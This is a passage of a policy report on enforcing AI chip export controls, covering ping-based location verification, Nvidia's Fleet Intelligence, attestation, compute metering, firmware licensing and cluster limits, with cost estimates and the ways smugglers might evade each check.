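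Megaspeed's history shows how hard it can be to trace a company's ownership. Within about a year, it passed from a Chinese gaming business to an offshore company and then to a Singaporean shell company. C4ADS, which specialises in this kind of research, could not determine with certainty whether the ultimate owners had ties to China. A neocloud with a small compliance team would have to answer the same question about many customers, usually before signing a contract. It could refuse customers whose ownership was unclear, but it would then turn away some lawful ones.

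An operator that correctly identifies its customer may still not know whether it needs a licence. A Chinese social media company could rent 2,000 H200s to run its recommender system, which is exempt from the licence requirement, and later use them to train a language model, which is not exempt. Checks on the company's location, name and owners would not reveal the change. The operator would have to inspect the customer's work, rely on the customer's word, or use chips that can prove what they are computing.

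## Can a chip's location be verified?

No existing method can give an AI chip's exact location. The most promising one times the chip's reply to a message and calculates how far away the chip could be. That should be enough to show whether the chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres in Johor it is in. The method also works only while the owner keeps the chip connected, so officials would be more likely to notice that a smuggled chip had stopped responding than to locate it in Shenzhen.

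### Timing a reply

Delay-based verification, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, adds a stopwatch to attestation, the signed exchange in which a chip proves its identity. A landmark server carries it out in four steps:

1. The landmark picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the signature back.
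3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. It calculates the greatest distance from which a signal could have made the round trip in that time.

The landmark does its own timing, so a wrong clock at the chip's end makes no difference.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The measured time covers the journey there and back, so only half of it counts towards the distance:

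maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the maximum possible distance. If a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms, whatever signed the reply is at most 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 ms. Even from Hainan, an island in China's far south almost 2,000 km away, a reply would take at least nearly 20 ms.

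Some radio and satellite links carry signals faster than fibre does. A cautious verifier can allow for them by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms. IAPS pointed out in its 2024 brief that nobody can beat this limit. At that speed, the 10 ms reply would put the signer within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

A quick reply proves that the signer is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because network congestion could delay a reply even from the next building. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The burden is therefore on owners to show that their chips are close to a landmark in a permitted country. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that deliberate delays would produce a very wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which regulators could treat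 as a sign of tampering.

The measured delay also includes the time the chip needs to sign the message. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange on their own, according to a technical outline from IAPS, so the server's ordinary processor handles the connection and relays messages that the AI chip has signed. If signing and relaying take 5 ms, the maximum distance grows by 500 km. The landmark could subtract a typical signing time, but the result would be an estimate rather than a firm limit.

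### Why real networks give looser answers

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away. It might travel 11,050 km, passing through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. Queues and equipment along the way add more time. Routes also depend on agreements between network companies, so two data centres on the same street may have quite different delays.

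These detours can make a chip fail the test even when it is where its owner says it is. After some experiments with real network delays, IAPS estimated that a strict test using the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm a nearby chip's location more than half the time.

Landmarks can give more useful results if they first time messages to each other. Because the distances between them are known, these timings show how far a message usually travels in, say, 15 ms in their region. The outline from IAPS proposes choosing, for each delay, a distance that covers about 95% of these measurements. This gives a much smaller area than the physical limit, but about one in 20 of the measured messages traveled farther. Someone could therefore use an unusually fast connection to make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS considers this attack possible in theory, but expects it to need considerable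 resources and to risk discovery.

Repeated measurements also help. In the outline, each landmark typically takes 20 readings and keeps the fastest. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reading gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance.

Several landmarks are better than one, because a chip with a poor connection to one may have a good connection to another. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur has a roundabout connection to Singapore and takes 26 ms to answer a landmark there. Based on that reply alone, it could be up to 2,600 km from Singapore, which doesn't rule out Hainan. If the chip also answers a landmark in Jakarta within 20 ms, it must be within 2,000 km of Jakarta. That rules out Hainan, which is about 2,700 km from Jakarta. Each further landmark may shrink the area where the chip could be.

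A landmark in Kuala Lumpur would probably do better than either. IAPS recommends putting landmarks in the countries that legally import many chips, and placing more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries. With enough landmarks, the system can tolerate a few that are faulty or controlled by an attacker.

### How accurate the estimates are

IAPS cites a 2022 experiment in Europe that located computers to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. Its 2024 brief mentions methods with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful, though half the estimates are less accurate than the median. CSET is less optimistic, putting the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

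An error of 100 km hardly matters when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it matters a great deal near some borders. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a difference of 1 ms in round-trip time. IAPS singles out the area around Taiwan and mainland China as needing especially dense coverage.

The published accuracy figures come from Europe and the United States, where networks are dense and well connected. Most of the smuggling routes in the court cases ran through Southeast Asia. In countries with less developed networks, traffic between two local addresses may leave the country and come back, which makes a chip appear farther away than it is. IAPS says accuracy in these countries still needs testing.

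The system only has to confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country, which is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. In 2024, IAPS thought that the harder task had several unsolved problems, but that the simpler check was worth adding to chips as soon as possible. If a chip in Johor is shown to be within 1,000 km of Singapore, it passes this check, even if the result doesn't identify the building.

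Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s, according to Transformer. This is good evidence that chips already on the market can be checked this way, but weaker evidence of how well the method would work on thousands of chips behind company firewalls, with some owners trying to falsify their chips' locations.

### Satellites, addresses, inventories and inspectors

Timing is the least precise of the common ways to locate a device. Its advantage is that it is harder to fake.

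| Method | What it relies on | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Signals that the device receives from satellites | 3 to 100 metres | Poor reception indoors, and cheap to fake |
| Internet-address lookup | Databases that link network addresses to places | Often a country or city | The address may not match the machine's location |
| Inventory software | Reports from the owner's own systems | As good as the reports | The owner may control what goes into it |
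| Video inspection | A live or recorded tour | A particular room, if genuine | Staged or artificial footage |
| Physical inspection | A person at the site | A particular machine | Cost, and inspectors whom the owner deceives or bribes |
| Delay-based verification | Timed, signed replies | About 30 km at best | Needs landmarks and a connected chip |

GPS reports a position to within a few metres in good conditions, but reception is poor inside a data centre full of metal. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and can be faked. IAPS cites a demonstration by University of Texas researchers, who steered an $80 million yacht off course with false signals that the ship's instruments did not detect. Another team faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200. Signals that a receiver can authenticate, such as those from Europe's Galileo satellites, would be safer. The IAPS outline suggests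 also using these near difficult borders, but the data centre would have to install an antenna.

Internet-address lookup needs no new equipment, because databases already match addresses to countries. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg and colleagues compared this method with timing measurements for 2,269 proxy servers, which pass on customers' internet traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else. Seven companies advertised the servers as being in 222 countries and territories. The timing measurements showed that a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. The address databases tended to agree with the companies.

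The study offers some support for delay-based checks, since timing exposed hundreds of false location claims that the databases had missed. But for another third of the servers, the measurements could not show whether the claimed location was true. The proxy companies also had less to lose than a smuggler and less reason to prepare for such a test.

Inventory software helps an honest company keep track of its chips, but a dishonest one may be able to feed it false information. Inspections by video or post have a similar problem, because the owner chooses what to film or send. In the IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) warns that owners could use AI to generate the video. Avellar would still use video inspections as a cheap second step when a timing check finds something odd, followed by a site visit if doubts remain.

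A visit can reveal details that timing cannot, such as which building the chips are in and whether anyone has opened the servers. But visits are slow and expensive, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show the risk of relying on serial numbers.

### CSET's assessment and the cost

The September 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compares all these methods. A method passes if it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Feldgoise explained the results the following month in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*

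The researchers compared timing with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. The result is less conclusive than the number of scenarios suggests, because they all share one model's assumptions. But it is plausible, since a server can test a chip every day for very little money, while an inspector's travel costs about the same on every trip.

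CSET describes the cost of a delay-based system as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It later estimated that the landmark servers alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The earlier estimate now looks low, though it was for a modest anti-smuggling check and the two may not describe the same system.

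Even at the higher figure, the system could be good value. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If a system costing $12.5 million a year led investigators to 1% of a year's total, it would cost about $5,600 for each chip found ($12.5 million ÷ 2,250), a small fraction of the chip's price. If smuggling were a tenth as common, the cost would be about $56,000 per chip, roughly what the chip is worth. Neither calculation includes the investigators' salaries or the value of the smuggling that the system deters, an amount Feldgoise considers unknowable.

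CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose their own method of verifying location. After a testing period, BIS could require the best method or continue to let companies choose. This would avoid writing an immature technology into law, but each company would have a reason to choose the cheapest and least demanding method that BIS accepted.

CSET wants one organisation to know where each chip is meant to be, even after several sales, and to be responsible for reporting any that are elsewhere. That could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, so that nobody with an interest in the results controls the measurements.

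Despite these recommendations, CSET does not strongly endorse location checks. It expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. Timing cannot reliably distinguish between nearby data centres or show who is using a chip. Well-resourced opponents could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, though part of the checks' benefit is that smugglers would have to spend money to do this.

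### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring tool, in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Nvidia's monitoring service was originally meant for maintenance. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, including the GPU's temperature, power use and workload, errors in its memory and links, and its software versions. The customer can then spot a failing chip or a group of idle servers. The program cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

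The part most relevant to smuggling is an integrity check, a form of attestation that runs daily or on demand. It passes or fails the GPU's identity and firmware, but does not show where the GPU is.

Nvidia says that customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify the location of their products for BIS audits, but its technical introduction does not explain how. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server readings and communication delays. The result is strong evidence if a landmark times a reply that the GPU itself has signed. If the location instead comes from the server's network address or a label the customer entered, Fleet Intelligence is closer to inventory software than to a location check.

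The integrity check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but it cannot confirm their identity cryptographically. Many of the chips in the court cases were Hopper models. The demonstrations on H100s suggest that the limitation is in Nvidia's service rather than the chips, so a later version of the service might remove it.

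Fleet Intelligence also covers a small part of the market. A leading developer may have more than 100,000 GPUs in one training cluster, and the middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 alone is 140,000. Nvidia's announcement gave no total for the GPUs in use, so the service's share is unknown. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia also did not say when the requirement would begin, which models it would cover or what would happen to a neocloud that refused.

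Making the service mandatory still matters. A neocloud that stops reporting may now have to explain why to Nvidia, its main supplier, which can refuse to sell it more chips. That threat would not deter a shell company that planned to disappear after one order, and the requirement would not cover a buyer that claimed to need the servers for its own research, because that buyer would not be a neocloud. For those buyers, Nvidia still relies on checks before a sale and visits to customers' sites, which it says will continue.

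Some sellers see an advantage in the tool. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a business in Malaysia, said his company would gladly use it if that helped honest customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Supporters of location checks have promised a similar bargain. But an official deciding whether to grant that approval would have to trust a service run by the company that profits from the sale, the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

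### Is it feasible?

By May 2025, Nvidia had acknowledged that chips could feasibly transmit "limited telemetry—including information on location and system configuration", according to AI Frontiers. This doesn't amount to accepting that secure verification is feasible, because the location a chip transmits could be false.

Bill Foster says Nvidia privately called the Chip Security Act's requirements feasible. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the toughest of the bill's options would require a GPU to send a ping when it comes online. But Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, could prevent smuggling.

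Foster's claim fits the technical evidence. In 2025 independent specialists told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. James Petrie, a security researcher and former Intel firmware engineer who worked on the flexHEG design, told AI Frontiers that he did not expect the update to take Nvidia much work.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the methods for tracking a chip as mature. Both descriptions are partly true. Digital signatures and network timing are decades old, but regulators have little experience using them together on expensive chips whose owners may want to cheat.

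How secure a location verification system must be depends on whom it has to catch, and IAPS describes three kinds of opponent. An American technology company tempted to cut corners will fear discovery, so basic security is enough to deter it. A shell company may spend much more but still wants to avoid notice, so the system must be exceptionally secure. A hostile state may spend heavily and not care whether anyone notices, so IAPS thinks only provably secure hardware or software would be enough. Existing chips with new firmware can probably meet the first standard. They may hinder many smugglers of the second kind, but nobody has shown that they meet the third standard.

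Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that even basic location tracking is unrealistic. Chips sit in servers inside complicated and often opaque data centres, and tracking them all in real time would take vast infrastructure and extensive international cooperation. This objection applies more to continuous tracking than to the delay-based proposals. A daily check would need perhaps a few hundred landmarks, which verifiers could rent from existing cloud companies. Daily checks would still require cooperation, because data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside. Each owner has to open a path through its firewall, and some foreign governments may object.

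### A missing chip is not a found chip

A timing check locates whatever holds the chip's device key, which could be another computer with a copy of the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of previously seen GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

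A smuggler doesn't need to copy a chip's key if nothing happens when the chip fails to respond. The owner of an H100 in a Shenzhen data centre can just block messages between the chip and the landmarks, because the chip can train a model without contacting them or Nvidia. A mobile phone, by contrast, has to register with a network before it can make a call, so phone companies can recognise a stolen handset and refuse to connect it.

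Lawfully held chips can also stop responding. Avellar points out that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many of the alleged diversions took place. A deadline for connecting new chips could narrow this gap. If a buyer in Penang had to connect its 800 new chips within 60 days of delivery, officials would know when to start asking about any that hadn't connected, though a smuggler would still have two months to divert them.

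Some lawful data centres have no outside connection. Military laboratories and companies with sensitive data may keep their machines off the internet, so timing over a network can't verify where their chips are. The House version of the Chip Security Act allows periodic audits instead. But if exemptions were easy to get, smugglers would have a reason to claim that their data centres were offline too.

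False alarms could use up the time the system is supposed to save. If landmarks checked 100,000 correctly located chips each week and 0.5% failed because of network trouble, the system would produce 500 alerts a week. If it waited for two failures in a row, and the failures were independent, only two or three chips would still be flagged (0.5% of 500). In practice the failures would not be independent, because a change in one cable route could make every chip in a building look too far away for months. A call to the network company might explain why even 5,000 chips at one site suddenly failed the check. IAPS recommends comparing readings over hours or days, and checking the route the messages took, before anyone begins a formal investigation.

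Waiting for a pattern of failures also gives a smuggler more time. If checks are weekly and an alert requires three failures, raising it would take up to about three weeks, by which time the chips could be in another country. Daily checks would shorten that to about three days. More frequent checks cost little once the landmarks exist, so it is probably better to check often and still require several failures before raising an alert.

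After an alert, officials know which chip has stopped responding, when and roughly where it last responded, and who was responsible for it, but not where it is now. If the missing chips came from one shipment, officials may be able to use the records to identify the company that ordered it and other shipments still on their way. To find the chips, they need shipping records, informants or a search of the right building. They might learn a chip's new location if its owner reconnected it and let it respond to a nearby landmark, but a smuggler has a strong incentive to avoid doing so.

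## Can a chip prove or limit what it is used for?

A location check cannot reveal what a chip is computing. Usage attestation has the chip sign a report about its work for people to act on, while firmware licensing stops or slows the chip when its licence runs out.

Methods for proving or limiting what a chip is used for are not ready for export enforcement. Nvidia's current chips can prove their identity and which firmware they run, but they cannot reliably report what work they do. Government licensing of AI chips, which would limit their use, exists mainly as published designs.

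### What a chip can attest today

Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips produce a signed report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. With Nvidia's own description of the last step, it goes roughly like this:

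1. When the GPU is switched on, a small security processor inside it starts first.
2. The security processor receives the firmware for the GPU's main control processor and checks Nvidia's signature on it. Firmware with a wrong signature does not start.
3. The GPU takes measurements (fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, and signs them with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture.

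In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's service compares these measurements with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds each firmware version. Most of that firmware is closed-source, so a foreign government would have to trust Nvidia's account of what the firmware does.

The same signed report is the basis of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. The server's CPU keeps the customer's programs in an encrypted, isolated area called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever it sends to the GPU. Before uploading anything, the customer checks reports from both the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's report includes a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch, which the GPU's report lacks.

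Confidential computing used to work on only one H100 at a time, which made it useless for large training runs, but on Blackwell it covers a whole server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested eight linked B200s with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed well-configured inference (running a finished model) by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. For a developer with 10,000 chips, the training slowdown is equivalent to losing 1,000 to 1,300 of them. The tests did not cover links between servers, and a leading training run uses thousands of servers.

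Confidential computing was designed to hide a customer's work, but a regulator wants to learn something about that work. Nvidia disables detailed profiling and precise timers in this mode because they could leak secrets. A regulator's meter would therefore have to run inside the protected area and release only agreed totals.

| Question about a chip | Does today's report answer it? | What could answer it |
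|---|---|---|
| Is it genuine? | Yes | The existing device key |
| Does it run the expected firmware? | Yes | The existing measurements |
| How much computation has it done? | No | A protected meter |
| For what model? | No | Training records that an inspector can check |
| For whom? | No | The operator's checks on its customers |

The processor's fingerprint of the launched software could help with the third and fourth questions. If a regulator had inspected a training program that counts its own operations, the fingerprint would show that the developer had launched that exact program. But developers change their training code constantly, and each change produces a new fingerprint that someone has to approve.

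### Counting operations

An H100 already has counters for its arithmetic operations, memory use, power consumption and traffic to other chips. A regulator could ask for signed readings at the beginning and end of each month and subtract the first from the second. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers this the cheapest of three proposed designs but the weakest against a dishonest owner. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. The second design puts meters in many small circuits across a new chip, and the third puts them in a separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

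Even an accurate count of operations does not identify the work, because a climate simulation and a language model can both keep a chip busy for weeks. Software can often distinguish the two by their patterns of power use, memory use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

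Identifying the model would take more detailed records. In one family of proposals, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used in between. An inspector then repeats the training for a few of those intervals and checks that the results match. This could show that the declared training produced the declared model, but the methods are still immature. The inspector also needs a computer that both sides trust, because the saved copies are valuable trade secrets.

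### Why one chip's total reveals little

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Its developer then has extra legal duties. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a formula for estimating the total:

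operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. The Commission's own examples assume 50%, and a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), the total is:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.28 × 10²⁵

This is just over the threshold. At 35% utilisation, the same chips would perform about 0.90 × 10²⁵ operations and stay below it. A regulator who knew only how many chips the developer used, and for how many days, could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. With a reliable meter, the regulator could measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

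An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. At 50% utilisation, the roughly 760 H200s that stay within the November rule's threshold would take about ten months to reach 10²⁵ operations. A limit on the number of chips therefore slows a large training run but does not prevent it.

Each H100 in the example performs 1.28 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/7,800 of the EU threshold, so its record would look like a month of ordinary work. To discover the training run, a regulator would have to collect readings from all 10,000 chips and establish that they were working on the same model. If the developer split the chips equally among four data centres, each site would report about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Ansari cites a RAND calculation for BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have presented the work as 58 separate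 jobs of 10²² operations each.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre account for as many of its chip-hours as possible, and that inspectors check whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run. The 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and reaching 10²⁵ operations at 50% utilisation takes about 5.6 million. If the owner can account for 5 million, the other 2.2 million are too few. But three months with the same gap would leave 6.6 million unexplained, which is enough. Unexplained hours at other data centres could also add to the total.

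A meter's total would differ from the legal total too. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer later discards. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and some calculations that a chip repeats to save memory. A meter would count all of this computation if it ran on the same chip, and miss any that ran elsewhere. Regulators could use the meter's reading to decide which developers to question, but they would still need developers' records to apply the law.

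### How a licence would work

Licensing does not require anyone to understand what the chip is computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest published design. Each licence is a small signed file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

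1. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and looks for a stored licence.
2. It checks the issuer's signature, using a public key contained in the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It subtracts from the meter as it runs.
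5. When the meter reaches zero, it stops computing and looks for another licence.

RAND's version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. In both versions, the allowance limits how long the chip can run, but its owner can use that time for anything. Ten thousand licensed H100s could still train a model above the EU threshold. Petrie chose to count cycles partly because every AI chip can do so, and because the firmware would not have to recognise particular kinds of work, which Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining had to do.

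The chip does not need a network connection, which is why the researchers call this offline licensing. The owner of an isolated data centre can send a list of chip identities to the issuer by email and carry the licence files back on a storage device.

Rising licence numbers prevent an owner from reusing an old licence only if the owner cannot turn back the chip's record of the latest number. The chip can keep this record in fuses, which change permanently when it writes to them. Petrie estimates that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits would need licences of at least 18 days each to last five years.

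Alternatively, the chip could guard against old replies the way attestation does, by putting a fresh random number in each request for the issuer to sign. The chip then needs no permanent record, but its owner has to contact the issuer after every restart.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for new chips that uses random numbers. Thousands of small circuits would each control an essential function, such as directing data across the chip, and each would need its own licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. Each circuit would have no usage allowance when the chip powers on. A licence would add to the allowance, which would then run down with use. The countdown is necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

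With Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues give as a precedent, customers pay for licences that unlock some features already built into their processors. This shows that licensing can work on mass-produced processors. It is weaker evidence that licensing would work against smugglers, because Intel's customers bought their chips legally and still have a working processor if they don't pay for the extra features.

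### Issuers, outages and mistakes

Petrie does not say who should issue licences, but thinks it should probably not be the chip's manufacturer, which might be reluctant to refuse them because doing so could hurt its reputation. The manufacturer could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences and set each owner's quota. BIS would be the obvious issuer for American export controls.

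The think tank CNAS (2024) suggested delivering new export rules to chips as software updates. With licensing, the issuer often doesn't need an update, because it can apply the new rule the next time an owner asks for a licence. BIS could have used this method to stop and then resume licence renewals for H20s in China in 2025.

A million chips with weekly licences would need 52 million renewals a year, so software would have to approve nearly all of them. The software would need accurate records of who owned each chip, which BIS does not have.

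Short licences let the issuer cut off a smuggler quickly, but they leave lawful owners little time to deal with a fault. A chip with three days left on its licence can keep running through a two-day network outage. For longer outages, Petrie suggests satellite links or physically transporting the licence files. Owners could also store spare licences, but so could smugglers, so Petrie would have regulators check that an owner had used its old licences before issuing more.

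A power cut is harder to deal with because, in both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its licence. Under the 2024 design, the chip can restart if it has a spare licence in storage. The 2025 design needs a fresh reply from the issuer, so a data centre that lost power and its network connection together could not resume work until it reached the issuer, even if its licences had six days left when the power failed.

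If a clerical error removed a hospital's chips from the issuer's register, the chips would stop working when their current licences ran out, which is one reason opponents object to kill switches. If the issuer licensed a smuggler's chips by mistake, it could not withdraw the licences, because the chips would not have to contact it again until those licences ran out.

The issuer's private key is the most dangerous point of failure. Someone who stole it could produce unlimited valid licences. If the issuer lost every copy, all the chips that depended on it would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several organisations must sign each licence. Requiring several signatures makes theft less useful, but it also means that delays at more organisations could interrupt renewals.

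### Limiting the size of a cluster

In RAND's "fixed set" design, the manufacturer assembles chips into a group with fast internal links and very slow links to anything outside. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips could answer users' questions normally, because text contains little data, but would work poorly as part of a larger training cluster.

During training, groups of chips must regularly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with a trillion parameters, the corrections total about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. Exchanging them once over a link limited to 1 gigabyte a second would take about 33 minutes. Conventional training exchanges corrections every few seconds, so the limit would make it impractically slow.

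Newer training methods exchange data much less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained on computers in several countries, needed to exchange data only once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each exchange over the same limited link would take about 20 seconds, less than 1% of that time. The limit would hardly affect a small model trained this way, but a trillion-parameter model would still spend almost as much time exchanging corrections as calculating them. If these methods continue to improve, a limit that works when engineers design a chip may no longer work by the time most data centres have that chip.

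O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip would check another's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and would refuse once it had reached its cap. Only an authority such as a regulator could raise the cap. An adjustable cap would suit a growing company better than a fixed set of chips, and would make it easier to replace broken chips, which are common in large clusters. However, an attacker could try to change the cap.

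Encrypted links could enforce such a cap, because a chip without the right key could not read data from neighbouring chips. O'Gara and colleagues expected future chips to need this encryption for confidential computing, and the Blackwell B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested have it. Blackwell therefore has one part of a cluster limit, although Nvidia uses it to protect data rather than to restrict the number of chips.

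O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised chips might be enough to defeat a cluster limit by connecting groups of chips that were supposed to be separate. Licensing does not have this weakness, because someone who wants to run 10,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the licensing on all 10,000.

### What exists, and what it would do to a smuggled chip

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already work, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build the "speculative" ones. The table adds whether each mechanism needs new silicon and how it would affect a smuggled chip whose owner never connects it to the outside world.

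| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | New silicon? | Effect on a smuggled chip that never connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation built on commercial features | Near-term | No | None, because nobody receives the report |
| Workload attestation | Requires R&D | Not necessarily | None, for the same reason |
| Metering | Requires R&D | Only for stronger designs | None, because nobody reads the meter |
| Licensing by firmware | Requires R&D | No | Stops it when its licences run out |
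| Licensing circuits across the chip | Requires R&D | Yes | Stops it when its allowance runs out or it restarts |
| Cluster limits in the chip | Speculative | Yes | Leaves it usable, but only in small groups |

The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and some rely on information that is already out of date. Ansari rated workload attestation partly on the basis that GPU confidential computing covered only a single chip, but Asad and Grunseid have since measured it on eight B200s. The lack of support across thousands of servers is still a good reason for the rating.

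Petrie was more optimistic about licensing in 2024, estimating that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. But Petrie's firmware was meant to be quick to deploy and would remain vulnerable to physical attack, while Ansari asks whether licensing would withstand a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough data centres had the new chips.

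Licensing would do the most against smuggling because it makes a smuggled chip worth less. A $3 million B300 server that arrived in Shenzhen with one 30-day licence in use and another in storage would run for at most 60 days. At American rents, it would need six years to earn back its price. Few people would buy it unless they expected to defeat the licensing or obtain more licences.

The licensing firmware would have to be on the chip before it was smuggled, and the chip would have to refuse older firmware that lacked the restriction. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do this, but licensing would not restrict the H100s already in China.

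A smuggler could also deceive the licence issuer without tampering with the chip. A shell company in Malaysia might apply for licences for servers that were already in Shenzhen, then send the licence files to the servers' new owner. The alleged false leases and dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that some smugglers would try this. The issuer could require a recent location check before each renewal, or an inspection if the data centre was offline. A chip that had passed neither would stop working when its licence expired, even if no investigator looked for it.

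## Can a chip resist the person who owns it?

A licensing scheme restricts a smuggled chip only if the new owner cannot remove the restriction. Location checks and usage reports have a similar weakness, because they too rely on a secret or a rule inside a device that someone else possesses. Designers can make such a device expensive to break into, but nobody has shown that an AI chip can withstand a well-equipped owner.

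A remote attacker who wants the device key of an H100 in Texas has to get through the data centre's network defences without anyone noticing. Administrators can cut off the connection, and Nvidia can fix the flaw with an update. An owner can take the same chip to a laboratory, work on it for a year with nobody watching, and refuse every update. If the first attempt ruins the chip, the owner can try again with the seven others in the server. The owner can also use the latest equipment against protections that the designers had to choose years earlier.

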